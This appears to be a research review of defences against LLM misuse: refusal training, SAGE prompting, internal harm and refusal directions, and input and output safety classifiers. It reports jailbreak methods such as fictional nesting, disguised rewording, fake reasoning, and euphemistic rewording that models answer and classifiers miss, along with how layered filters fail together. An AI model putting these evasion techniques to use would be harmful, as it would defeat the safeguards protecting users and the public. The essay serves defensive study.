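Defenders reply that a verifier can demand answers that are easier to check. If the person who multiplied the primes also supplies them, checking is easy again. If someone submits a program too convoluted to follow, the verifier can ask for a clearer one. Many websites similarly let users format comments in Markdown, a simple markup language, but not in HTML, where harmful code is harder to rule out. A provider could likewise require its model to answer in plain language. But misusers have no reason to cooperate, so the verifier will sometimes have to refuse honest users who want something it cannot check.

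The critics' main point is that adversaries make recognition harder. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because reviewers do not have to catch every error, but an adversary can search for the errors they miss and exploit them reliably. This weakens the argument that a generator has to refuse every harmful prompt while a verifier only has to recognize the answer, because the verifier has to recognize that answer in every form the adversary can get the generator to write.

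Defenders answer that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. They cite the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking programs. Even laypeople can often recognize the trick when someone explains it. This is a good reason to expect that people can check reports of security holes, but it is less relevant to a filter that has to decide within seconds, because the filter gets no such explanation unless another model provides one.

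Much of this debate is about whether people can safely delegate work to AI systems and check the results. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth, an alignment researcher, guesses that his colleague Paul Christiano considers checking solutions generally easy, and infers that delegation would then be viable in a deep sense. Other participants doubt that Christiano holds such a strong view. A commenter on Wentworth's piece gives the example of a shopper who cannot easily verify which fridge is best by their own long-term values, and thinks this is because the question is not precisely defined. The same problem applies to misuse, because many judgments of harm are not precisely defined either.

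### Whether the guard must be as capable as the model

Ball and colleagues' theorems rule out input filters much weaker than the model. They do not show how powerful a filter must be to work, or that one as powerful as the model would succeed, so they do not establish the paper's conclusion that "resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability". Gluch and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might find inputs that fool an equally powerful filter too.

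The case for what researchers call safety-capability parity can also be made more simply, without cryptography. A filter can judge only what it can interpret. If the model can read a rare language or a cipher that the filter cannot, a user can write a harmful request in it and get past the filter. Each new skill of this kind gives attackers another opening until the filter learns it too. This is a strong argument that the filter must be able to interpret whatever the model can read and write.

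The filter does not necessarily need all of the model's abilities. Recognizing that a text explains how to make a nerve agent takes less knowledge of chemistry than working out the method. The filter also doesn't have to determine whether the method would work, as long as the developer is willing to block wrong recipes along with right ones. Blocking a subject more broadly reduces the expertise the filter needs, but it also blocks more requests from chemistry students.

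Gluch and colleagues offer another reason to doubt the value of a very capable filter. They argue that if the filter were as capable as the untrusted model, one could use the filter instead. Ball and colleagues make the same objection to Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals and could monitor less trustworthy ones. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a monitor must be as intelligent as the system it oversees. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then keep the untrusted system.

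This objection makes sense if the danger comes from the model itself. In misuse, the danger comes from the user, and replacing the model with the filter would only give that user another generator to jailbreak. A second copy of the same model can help if it only labels outputs and makes different mistakes in that role. Gluch and colleagues' other objection applies better to misuse. An equally capable filter is as hard to align as the model, so adding one may only move the problem to the filter.

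The parity argument assumes that a system that can produce a text can also assess it, which is not always true. The generative AI paradox is that models can produce expert-looking work and then fail basic questions about it, whereas people usually need to understand a subject before they can do expert work in it. The smaller models in Song and colleagues' sudoku tests fit this pattern, while the newer GPT 5.4 did the opposite on basketball scores. Both tests are about correctness, but a model could miss an error in a recipe for a poison and still recognize that the recipe is for a poison.

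### A guarantee or an advantage

These arguments show that no filter can catch every harmful output of every possible model while letting ordinary text through. But the generator can't be guaranteed safe either. Glukhov and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing misaligned output, some prompt can make its expected output arbitrarily misaligned. Since neither system can be perfect in the worst case, impossibility theorems cannot establish which is easier to make reliable.

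A verifier may still have a practical advantage, because an attacker who uses a code against a filtered system has to get the request past the filter, have the model decode it and answer correctly, get the answer past the filter too, and then decode it. Each step can fail, and an attacker who faces only the model's refusals can skip most of them. How much this protects a system depends on how often those steps fail, which only experiments can show.

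## The case that a model can be trained to act on the harm it recognizes

Both cases so far compare a generator with a separate verifier. A third view is that the more important gap is within the generator. On this view, a model can often tell that a request is harmful but answers it anyway, because its training never properly connected recognizing harm with refusing. Better training could connect the two and reduce the developer's need for a separate verifier. There is fairly good evidence that models answer requests they recognize as harmful, but little evidence that the proposed fixes hold up against a determined attacker.

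### Models that answer what they flag

In *Why Not Act on What You Know?*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2025) sent jailbreak prompts to open models as a user would and recorded whether the replies were harmful. They separately asked each model whether the same requests were harmful. One set of prompts used DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged 100% of these prompts as harmful but avoided giving a harmful reply to only 34%.

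A second test used 500 prompts made with ReNeLLM, which rewords a harmful request and hides it in an innocent-looking task, such as filling in a table. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B flagged 84% of the prompts but resisted only 8%. The table shows the percentages for all five models in this test.

| Model | Flagged as harmful | Withstood | Flagged, but answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67 | 53 | 26.4 |
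| Llama-3.1-70B | 92 | 35 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | 8 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 21 | 79.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99 | 37 | 62.6 |

The last column is the most direct evidence, because it shows how many prompts a model failed to act on despite its own judgment. The larger Llama and Qwen models flagged more prompts than the smaller ones, but the larger Llama withstood fewer than the smaller Llama. Greater ability apparently improved recognition without reliably improving refusal.

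Every prompt in this test was harmful, so a model that labeled everything harmful would have scored 100% in the first column. That column measures recall but not the false-positive rate, so it may overstate how well the models can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a post from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, describes a similar mismatch in commercial models. It reports results from BELLS, CeSIA's benchmark for systems that monitor chatbots for misuse. BELLS has 990 plain prompts, split equally among benign, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 variants that use jailbreak techniques. In tests from early 2025, asking a general-purpose model whether a prompt was harmful worked better than using the specialized monitoring products. Two of the products, which are designed mainly to detect jailbreaks and similar attacks, flagged none of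 the plainly worded prompts in some of the most dangerous categories.

Yet the general-purpose models often answered prompts that they had flagged as harmful. The post reports rates of up to 30% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and above 50% for Mistral Large, but the measure it plots also counts prompts that a model called benign and then refused. A model can also reasonably flag a borderline prompt, such as a question about picking locks, and still give a careful, harmless answer. The share of flagged prompts that led to harmful answers could therefore be much lower.

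Both studies tested whether models recognize harmful prompts. *LLM Self Defense* (2023), an early paper on self-checking, tested responses instead. It collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses from each of two models, GPT-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then showed each response to a fresh copy of a model and asked whether the text was harmful. Both models caught 98% of their own harmful responses when the question came after the text.

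GPT-3.5 flagged none of its own harmless responses as harmful, while Llama 2 flagged 9% of its own. When the question came before the text, Llama 2 flagged 42%, including instructions for opening a spreadsheet. The test was also small and fairly easy. It used 50 harmful responses, so 98% means one miss, and the researchers had selected explicitly harmful responses by hand.

The difference between prompts and completions matters for the third view. A model that recognizes a harmful prompt could have refused at the start, but one that recognizes its own finished answer as harmful might not have been able to foresee what it would write. It would have to learn to anticipate the harm as well as to act on it.

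### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

If recognition and refusal are separate skills, they should leave separate traces in the model's internal computations. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which it updates at each layer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template markers between the request and the reply.

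At each position, they averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it answered, then checked which average the model's mistakes resembled. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model answered mostly resembled the harmful ones it refused. After the markers, they resembled the harmless ones it answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the opposite pattern. The first position therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse.

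To test whether these patterns affect behaviour, Zhao and colleagues changed the hidden states directly. At each layer, they computed a harmfulness direction,

v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless),

where μ is the average hidden state at the end of the request. They computed a refusal direction in the same way from refused and answered requests, using the position after the markers. Adding v to the hidden states of harmless requests at the most effective layer made Llama-3-8B refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals in the other two models.

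Since both directions can cause refusals, the researchers needed a task in which the two would have different effects. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction thus changed the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly made it more likely to say no.

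These measurements suggest that a model can still recognize harm when some jailbreaks stop it from refusing. Optimized suffixes and jailbreak templates lowered the refusal signal but often left the harm signal high, although persuasive rewording sometimes lowered both. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. It began to answer such requests, but its harm signal barely changed. This is good evidence for the third view's claim about training, because the fine-tuning changed what the model did with little effect on what it recognized.

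The same paper also shows a limit on how much a model could gain by acting on this signal. Zhao and colleagues used the internal signal as a classifier, called Latent Guard, and tested it on harmful requests that the models had answered. It flagged 93.9% of them for Llama-2-7B, but only 59.3% for Llama-3-8B and 54.6% for Qwen2-7B. At the threshold they used, the signal missed more than 40% of the harmful requests that the two newer models answered, so training those models to act on it would not have stopped those answers.

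Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, intervened on the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models and gave each weight w the score

w × ∂L/∂w,

where L is larger the less probable the model finds those answers. A negative score means that setting w to zero should make the harmful answers less probable. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, but spared any that were also important for ordinary tasks. They removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

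The models then produced far less harmful content under a range of jailbreaks. When the researchers started the reply with the opening of a harmful answer, the models went back to refusing. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often wrote incoherent text. Weights chosen using examples of malware also mattered for unrelated harms such as hate speech.

The models largely kept their ability to detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. To measure this, the researchers had to write the start of the reply themselves, because the altered models tended to refuse even questions about whether a request was harmful.

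The separation was clearer in models with safety training. Across training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3-7B, Orgad and colleagues could weaken harmful generation independently of refusal only once its developers had trained it to prefer acceptable answers. This fits the idea that training shapes the gap, although the researchers acknowledge that the effects of safety training are hard to separate from those of further training in general.

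The result partly supports the third view, because it suggests that a model could understand harm without being able to produce it. But if the two abilities depend on largely different weights, teaching a model to recognize harm better may not stop it from producing harm. Removing the weights also had side effects, such as making the model refuse more harmless questions about money. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the lost ability, so the method would not protect a model whose weights are public. The paper presents it as a research tool rather than a defence ready for use.

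### Telling the model to judge first

Ding and colleagues propose a fix that needs no training. Their method, SAGE (Self-Aware Guard Enhancement), places instructions before the user's request. The instructions tell the model to look for harmful content, then break the task into parts to check for hidden harm. If the model finds anything harmful, it must refuse and explain why; otherwise, it should help. The model judges the request and responds to it in a single run.

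Without a defence, seven jailbreak techniques succeeded on average 57% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, 67% against Qwen2.5-7B and 74% against Gemma-2-9B. With SAGE, these rates fell to 1%, 1% and 5%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, tested only with DeepInception and ReNeLLM, the average fell from 85% to 0%.

These rates count an attack as successful whenever the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. That favors SAGE, because its instructions tell the model to begin refusals with "I cannot assist". But Ding and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5, and the average for Llama fell from 3.20 to 1.06, so the improvement is not just in phrasing.

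When the researchers removed the rule about how to respond and left only the instruction to look for harm, the success rate of two of the harder techniques against Gemma rose from 0% to 87%. Some of the replies counted as successes were probably harmless discussions of the request, because their average harm rating was 2.05, compared with 4.45 for the undefended model. Even so, the model needed an explicit instruction to refuse requests it judged harmful.

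Ding and colleagues also compared SAGE with the *LLM Self Defense* check, in which the model reviews its finished answer. With that check, attacks still succeeded an average of 7% of the time against Llama, 25% against Gemma and 29% against Qwen. It also took 14.4 seconds per request with Llama, compared with 5.6 for SAGE, partly because SAGE can refuse before the model writes an answer. These results favor judging first, but the competing verifier was a model with no training for the task, prompted with a one-line question, so they are weak evidence about how SAGE would compare with a trained classifier.

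SAGE changed the three open models' scores on school mathematics and general knowledge by at most three percentage points, though GPT-4o rated their replies as less engaging. None of these tests focused on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a rule to refuse if the model detects "any harmful elements" seems most likely to cause mistaken refusals.

### Rewarding safe outputs

In their safe-completions method, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI use judgments of safety to train the model, rewarding it with the product of each output's helpfulness and safety scores.

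Suppose someone asks how to ignite a firework mixture, and each answer is scored from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. Full technical instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general chemistry and recommends a licensed professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model can learn to give this last answer to everyone, without working out who has bad intentions.

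OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way and reported that the model became more helpful. It also reported that the model became safer, especially on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the results suggest that a better training target can improve safety without more refusals. This training also complicates the BELLS measure, because a model trained this way should often answer prompts that it would flag, as long as its answers are safe.

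This approach still needs a verifier, but moves it into training, where it produces the safety scores. If the verifier misses the harm in a detailed and dangerous answer, that answer earns a high reward. Training on such errors could affect the model's behaviour long after training ends.

### Training a model to verify its own answers

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the third view more literally in *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification*. They trained three models as verifiers and tested whether this made them safer generators. The models have 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and write out their reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek made them by training smaller open models on the output of its R1 model.

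Zhang and colleagues began with a finding that seems to contradict Ding and colleagues. The usual safety training made the models' answers safer but did not reliably improve their ability to judge whether an answer was safe, and the 8-billion-parameter model got worse at it. But Ding and colleagues tested models only on harmful prompts, while Zhang and colleagues used a mixture of safe and unsafe answers, so a model could not score well just by judging everything unsafe. Their models also had little safety training to begin with.

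In their method, SInternal, the model wrote eight answers to each of several thousand prompts. For each harmful prompt that drew both safe and unsafe answers, the researchers kept one of each. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then wrote an assessment of each answer they kept, with reasons and a verdict. The researchers trained the model to reproduce about 6,000 of these assessments, and gave it no examples of how to respond to users.

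The model's own answers nevertheless became safer. Each table cell gives the figure before and after this training. The F1 score combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly.

| Measure | 7B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score when judging answers | 48.4 → 85.9 | 71.6 → 89.0 | 71.1 → 89.3 |
| Attack success, WildJailbreak (%) | 56.0 → 21.6 | 48.4 → 13.6 | 44.4 → 6.8 |
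| Attack success, Fortress (%) | 39.0 → 22.6 | 51.2 → 18.6 | 52.6 → 19.2 |
| Attack success, HCoT (%) | 100 → 92 | 100 → 94 | 100 → 90 |
| Harmless but risky-sounding requests answered (%) | 90.8 → 89.6 | 96.0 → 92.0 | 95.6 → 98.0 |

The F1 scores are less impressive than they look. Claude supplied both the training assessments and the correct labels for this test, so the scores partly measure agreement with Claude. The paper reports that random guessing scores 60 to 64. If the guesses were coin flips and F1 was calculated in the standard way, one label was much more common than the other, and always choosing it would have scored about 87 to 94.

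The attack results are better evidence, because a different model judged them. Fortress is the fairer of the first two attack benchmarks, because some training prompts came from the other, WildJailbreak. On Fortress, all three models also had lower attack success rates than versions trained to imitate safe reasoning and answers, whose rates ranged from 26% to 48%.

The reasons in the assessments were important, since training the 14-billion-parameter model on the verdicts alone only lowered attack success on Fortress from 52.6% to 46.8%. The training also increased how often the model considered the safety of its own response while reasoning under attack, from 16.0% to 50.4% of the time. Whenever the original model had done so, it had responded safely. This fits the idea that models often fail because they don't check, although the prompts that made the original model check may have been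 the most obviously harmful ones.

HCoT, which uses fake reasoning to lead the model towards compliance, still succeeded at least 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then added reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. This lowered HCoT's success rate to 64%, 38% and 62%, while the same reinforcement learning from other starting points left it at 78% or more. Verification training therefore seems to have provided a better starting point, but HCoT still often succeeded. The reinforcement learning also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 80% to 60%, though the score fell for the other versions of that model too.

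Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models still tend to be worse at verifying safety than at generating safe answers. This is the reverse of the gap on which the third view is based. Developers may often have to teach a model to recognize harm before they can teach it to act on what it recognizes.

### Attacks designed against the repair

The seven jailbreak techniques that Ding and colleagues used all predate SAGE, and Zhang and colleagues relied on existing benchmarks. This matters because the fine-tuned models in the Purple Problem failed against new attacks even with a perfect definition, so a model trained on imperfect judgments of harm could well fail in the same way.

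Another weakness of SAGE is that the model reads the attacker's text while it judges the request, so an attacker who knows about the instructions can try to influence the judgment directly. This is harder to do with a separate output classifier. Stronger recognition may also have a downside, since researchers reported in 2026 that attackers can exploit it.

Most of the models in these studies are also small or old. The largest effects come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the commercial models date from 2025 or earlier. Many newer models reason before they answer, which might give them some of the protection that SAGE provides. But four jailbreak techniques still succeeded against DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, 84% of the time on average. The rate fell to 0% when Ding and colleagues added SAGE's instructions.

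Each time attackers find a new weakness, repairing the generator also takes more work than updating a separate classifier. The developer has to retrain the whole model and check that it still writes code and answers harmless questions as well as before. A developer with a separate classifier can retrain only the classifier. However, a commenter on the CeSIA post points out that using a model to monitor itself on every request roughly doubles the computation, whereas a model that has learned to act on its own judgment needs no second pass.

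## Whether classifiers miss the same requests that models answer

A classifier adds no protection when it flags a request that the model would have refused anyway. Suppose a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests, and a classifier flags only the other 90. Its recall is 90%, but the user still gets all 10 harmful answers. A classifier that flagged only those 10 requests would have a recall of 10% and would block every harmful answer.

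The chance that harm gets through is again a product of two chances:

P(model answers) × P(verifier misses, given that the model answers).

Developers usually report recall over a whole set of harmful requests. If the model refuses most of the set, this number mostly reflects requests on which the verifier made no difference. It is a good estimate of the second factor only if the verifier's misses are unrelated to the model's. They may be related, since many classifiers are themselves language models with extra training.

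### One request in three wordings

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested this with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 rewrote each request to give three versions that differ in explicitness. The blunt version states the harmful aim, the direct version names it in neutral words, and the indirect version only implies it, often through a euphemism or a fictional frame. In one example, a demand for a plan to rob an old woman becomes a question about how a character in a story might take advantage of a neighbour. Two annotators checked 100 of these sets and judged that the three versions asked for the same thing in 97% and 100% of cases. They often disagreed with which of the direct and blunt versions was meant to be more explicit, so the comparison between the indirect version and the other two is more reliable.

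Karne sent each version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted a version as answered if at least one reply gave the help requested. The model answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one.

Two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful for 297 of the 344 requests, and two annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful. The graders and annotators judged the answers against the original request, not the softer wording the model had received. Their ratings therefore show that the answers would help someone with the original aim. The softer versions may still be milder questions that deserve an answer, since a novelist could send the same question about a neighbour for a harmless reason. Karne could hold the intent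 fixed because the benchmarks supplied it, but a model or classifier has only the text.

### What the classifiers missed

Karne then ran seven input classifiers on the same requests. Four are separate language models: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. The other three use Gemma's hidden states. Two are probes, which are small classifiers trained on them, and the third is Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built from a model's internal harm signal. Karne set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.

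The first three columns of numbers give the percentage of all 647 requests that each classifier flagged. The next two split the indirect requests into those Gemma refused and those it answered. The last column gives the number of requests the classifier missed, out of the 344 that softer wording unlocked.

| Classifier | Indirect | Direct | Blunt | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered | Missed, of 344 |
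|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15 | 77 | 94 | 26 | 4 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40 | 89 | 99 | 55 | 26 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 | 63 | 47 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59 | 74 | 76 | 63 | 55 | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43 | 79 | 94 | 67 | 21 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45 | 94 | 99 | 71 | 22 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44 | 72 | 87 | 66 | 24 | 261 |

As the wording got more explicit, every classifier flagged more requests and the model answered fewer. At each level of explicitness, every classifier flagged a larger share of the requests that the model refused than of those it answered. The difference was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect requests, but on direct requests gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 78% of the refused ones and 39% of the answered ones.

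The model answers 11% of direct requests, and Llama Guard 3 catches only 35% of those, so about 7% of direct requests (0.11 × 0.65) get past both. Llama Guard 3 misses 23% of direct requests overall, so if the two kinds of failure were independent, only about 2.5% (0.11 × 0.23) would get through.

If the model's and classifier's failures were independent, 45% of indirect requests would get through, compared with the actual 50%. The overlap adds little here because the classifier already misses so many of these requests. It matters more when the three levels are combined, because softer wording makes both failures more likely. If users sent the three versions equally often, nearly 20% of requests would get through, compared with about 8% under independence. All of these figures give the attacker eight tries at the model, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

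The classifiers don't miss answered requests only because those requests are milder. Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, and in every category the four separate language models, taken together, caught refused requests more often than answered ones. Requests within a category can still differ in severity, but this can't explain why the same request becomes harder to catch when it is worded more softly. The pattern also held for a second model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Softer wording led it to answer 470 requests that it otherwise refused, and even the best of the four classifiers missed 195 of them.

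Looser thresholds help some classifiers considerably. If WildGuard flags 10% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%, it misses 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177. But blocking one ordinary prompt in ten would make a chatbot very annoying to use, and Cunningham and colleagues reported a false-positive rate 200 times lower for their deployed system.

### Explicitness as a shared cue

Karne's explanation is that the model and the classifiers both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Gemma's internal harm signal fell as the wording softened. The signal averaged 3.1 for indirect requests that the model refused and 1.2 for those it answered, measured in units of its standard deviation on ordinary prompts. Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1 fell between these averages. These results weaken the case for training models to act on the harm they recognize, because they seem to recognize much less harm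 in softly worded requests.

To test whether wording causes a classifier's verdict to change, Karne intervened inside Qwen3Guard. Let h be the classifier's internal activations for a request. The average shift from indirect to blunt wording is

e = average of (h_blunt − h_indirect).

Karne computed e from half of the requests. He then added a multiple of it, αe, to the activations for indirect requests in the other half, without changing their text. The test used only requests that Gemma had answered. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of them with no shift, 91% with half the average shift (α = 0.5) and 100% with the full shift. With random shifts of the same size, it flagged 26% to 28%.

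The shift might have worked only because blunt wording raises the classifier's estimate of harm. Karne therefore removed the part of e that lay along the classifier's harm direction, and the full shift still raised the rate to 85%. A shift computed from blunt and indirect versions of harmless requests raised it to 96%. These results are good evidence that wording itself affects the verdict, though only for one classifier. Information about harm may remain in other directions. Karne also applied the shift only to harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the shift would make the classifier flag harmless ones too.

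*GLiGuard* (2026) points to a similar weakness in another classifier, whose misses include requests that imply harm without any explicit harm words. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 15 models on reworded requests, some with persuasive framing. They found that Llama Guard 3's scores helped to predict whether a particular model would refuse a request, even after they accounted for whether the request was harmful and how many other models refused it. Llama Guard 3 has no access to those models, so the classifier and the models probably respond to some of the same features of the text.

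Mishra and colleagues also compared classifiers based on a model's hidden states with the model's own refusals. They set each classifier to flag exactly as many harmless requests as the model refused. If r is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, the classifier's advantage in recall over those refusals is

(1 − r) × recall on answered requests − r × (1 − recall on refused requests).

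Only the first term can be positive, so any advantage must come from requests the models answered. Classifiers that used the state just before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32%. But the classifiers' scores closely followed the refusal decision, and part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' list of stock phrases missed. The state at the end of the request was less closely tied to refusal but also less useful. In every model, the original Latent Guard, which uses that state, ranked requests by harm less accurately than a simple classifier based on word frequencies.

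### Training a classifier to ignore wording

If classifiers rely on explicitness because of their training examples, training them on different examples should help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197, again setting the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table gives percentages. XSTest consists of harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. The last column is average recall on 24 sets of harmful requests from other benchmarks.

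| Training examples | Recall on answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | XSTest requests flagged | Recall on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
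| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty | 88 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 |

Training on harmful requests in all three wordings nearly eliminated the misses, but the classifier then flagged 16% of harmless, indirectly worded requests. Its training data had included indirect wording only in harmful examples, and it apparently learned to associate that wording with harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false positives and left recall at 89%.

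The classifier flagged 9.4% of the XSTest requests, up from 0.4%. Karne halved that rate by adding harmless examples that contained alarming words and penalizing changes in how the classifier labeled harmless text. A more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, reduced recall on harmful requests with persuasive framing from 36% to 3.5%. Most of these added requests were indirect, so the classifier seems to have learned to treat indirect requests as safe.

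The rise from 24% to 89% probably overstates the benefit, because the training and test requests came from the same benchmarks and the same model had rewritten them. The rise from 44% to 55% on other benchmarks is a fairer estimate. The experiment still suggests that the original classifier missed many softened requests because of its training, not because the text lacked the necessary information. It also supports the claim that verifiers are easier to train, since a few thousand examples changed the classifier substantially.

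### Stacking classifiers

Developers often use several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. The model's own refusal can count as a layer too. For Gemma and Llama Guard 3 on direct requests, ρ comes to about 0.35, which accounts for the difference between 2.5% and 7%. A second layer still helps unless it misses everything that gets past the first, but it helps less when ρ is high.

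Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven classifiers, counting a request as caught if either one flagged it. At a combined false-positive rate of 1%, the best pair missed 163 of the 344 requests, more than the 153 that gpt-oss-safeguard missed alone. One pair did better when Karne averaged the two classifiers' rankings, missing 133. All seven classifiers together missed 184, again at a false-positive rate of 1%.

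The limit on false positives seems to explain most of this, though Karne attributes it to a shared blind spot. Two classifiers together flag more harmless prompts than either does alone, so each needs a stricter threshold to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%. At those thresholds, the best pair would have missed 149 requests even if its two classifiers had failed independently. Most other pairs also missed about as many as independent failures would predict. All 344 requests had already got past the model in a softer wording, so the comparison leaves out much of the variation in how explicit requests are, which makes the classifiers fail together.

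Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that differences between requests can explain much of the correlation. They tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, and attacked each one separately with a search that took the safeguard into account. For each pair of safeguards, they compared which of 100 harmful requests the attack got the model to answer. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding pairs that included the one guard model. But two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had a correlation of 0.62. How easily the unprotected model answered each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation between the safeguards.

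This experiment used a different prompt against each safeguard, so it measured whether both are vulnerable to the same requests, not whether one prompt would get past both. Combining different kinds of checks may help stop a single prompt from doing so. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on the actions of AI agents. Two language models each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When a set of fixed rules was paired with a language model, their misses were close to independent.

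### Jailbreaks that leave the request visible

The guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, which checked both prompts and answers, did far better than the other safeguards. It cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%. That attack placed fluent sentences before the harmful request but left the request itself unchanged, so the guard could still detect the explicit wording that Karne's rewrites removed. A second type of attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time despite the guard.

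*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, first released in 2025 and published in 2026, reports the reverse of Karne's pattern. Among ReNeLLM's disguised requests to the open model Mistral-7B, an earlier version of Llama Guard flagged 88% of the prompts that succeeded and 69% of those that failed. This may be because a failed attack is not always a refusal. If a disguise confuses the model so much that it gives a useless answer, the filter may not understand the request either.

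Whether a classifier misses the same harmful requests that the model answers seems to depend on how the attacker gets an answer. A jailbreak can stop the model from refusing while leaving the request in plain words, so an input classifier still has a good chance of catching it. Softer wording removes evidence that both the model and the classifier rely on, so both may fail.

The study's main finding, that at least one filter detected nearly every jailbreak technique, does not account for false positives. Meta's PromptGuard, one of the six filters, flagged almost all of the jailbreak prompts, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in a separate test of plainly worded prompts on sensitive topics. In that test, Llama Guard caught 96% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's o3 caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%.

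In a small follow-up, the researchers let one attack, TAP, keep revising its prompt until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter.

### Classifiers that read the answer

The main limitation of Karne's study is that all seven classifiers read only the requests, not the models' answers. A softly worded question can still lead to an explicit answer, such as a list of steps, that an output classifier could recognize. The 297 harmful ratings do not show how often this happened, because the graders could compare each answer with the original request, which an output classifier would not have. Several of the classifiers Karne used can also grade answers, so this would be fairly easy to test.

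*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* tested filters on completions. Four of the jailbreak techniques it used each succeeded against Mistral-7B at least 94% of the time, so nearly all the completions were harmful. Given only the completions, Llama Guard flagged 69% to 99% of them, depending on the technique, while OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 34% to 94% and o3 flagged 86% to 99%. A capable output classifier can therefore catch most of what a jailbroken model writes, at least when the attacker has not tried to evade the classifier.

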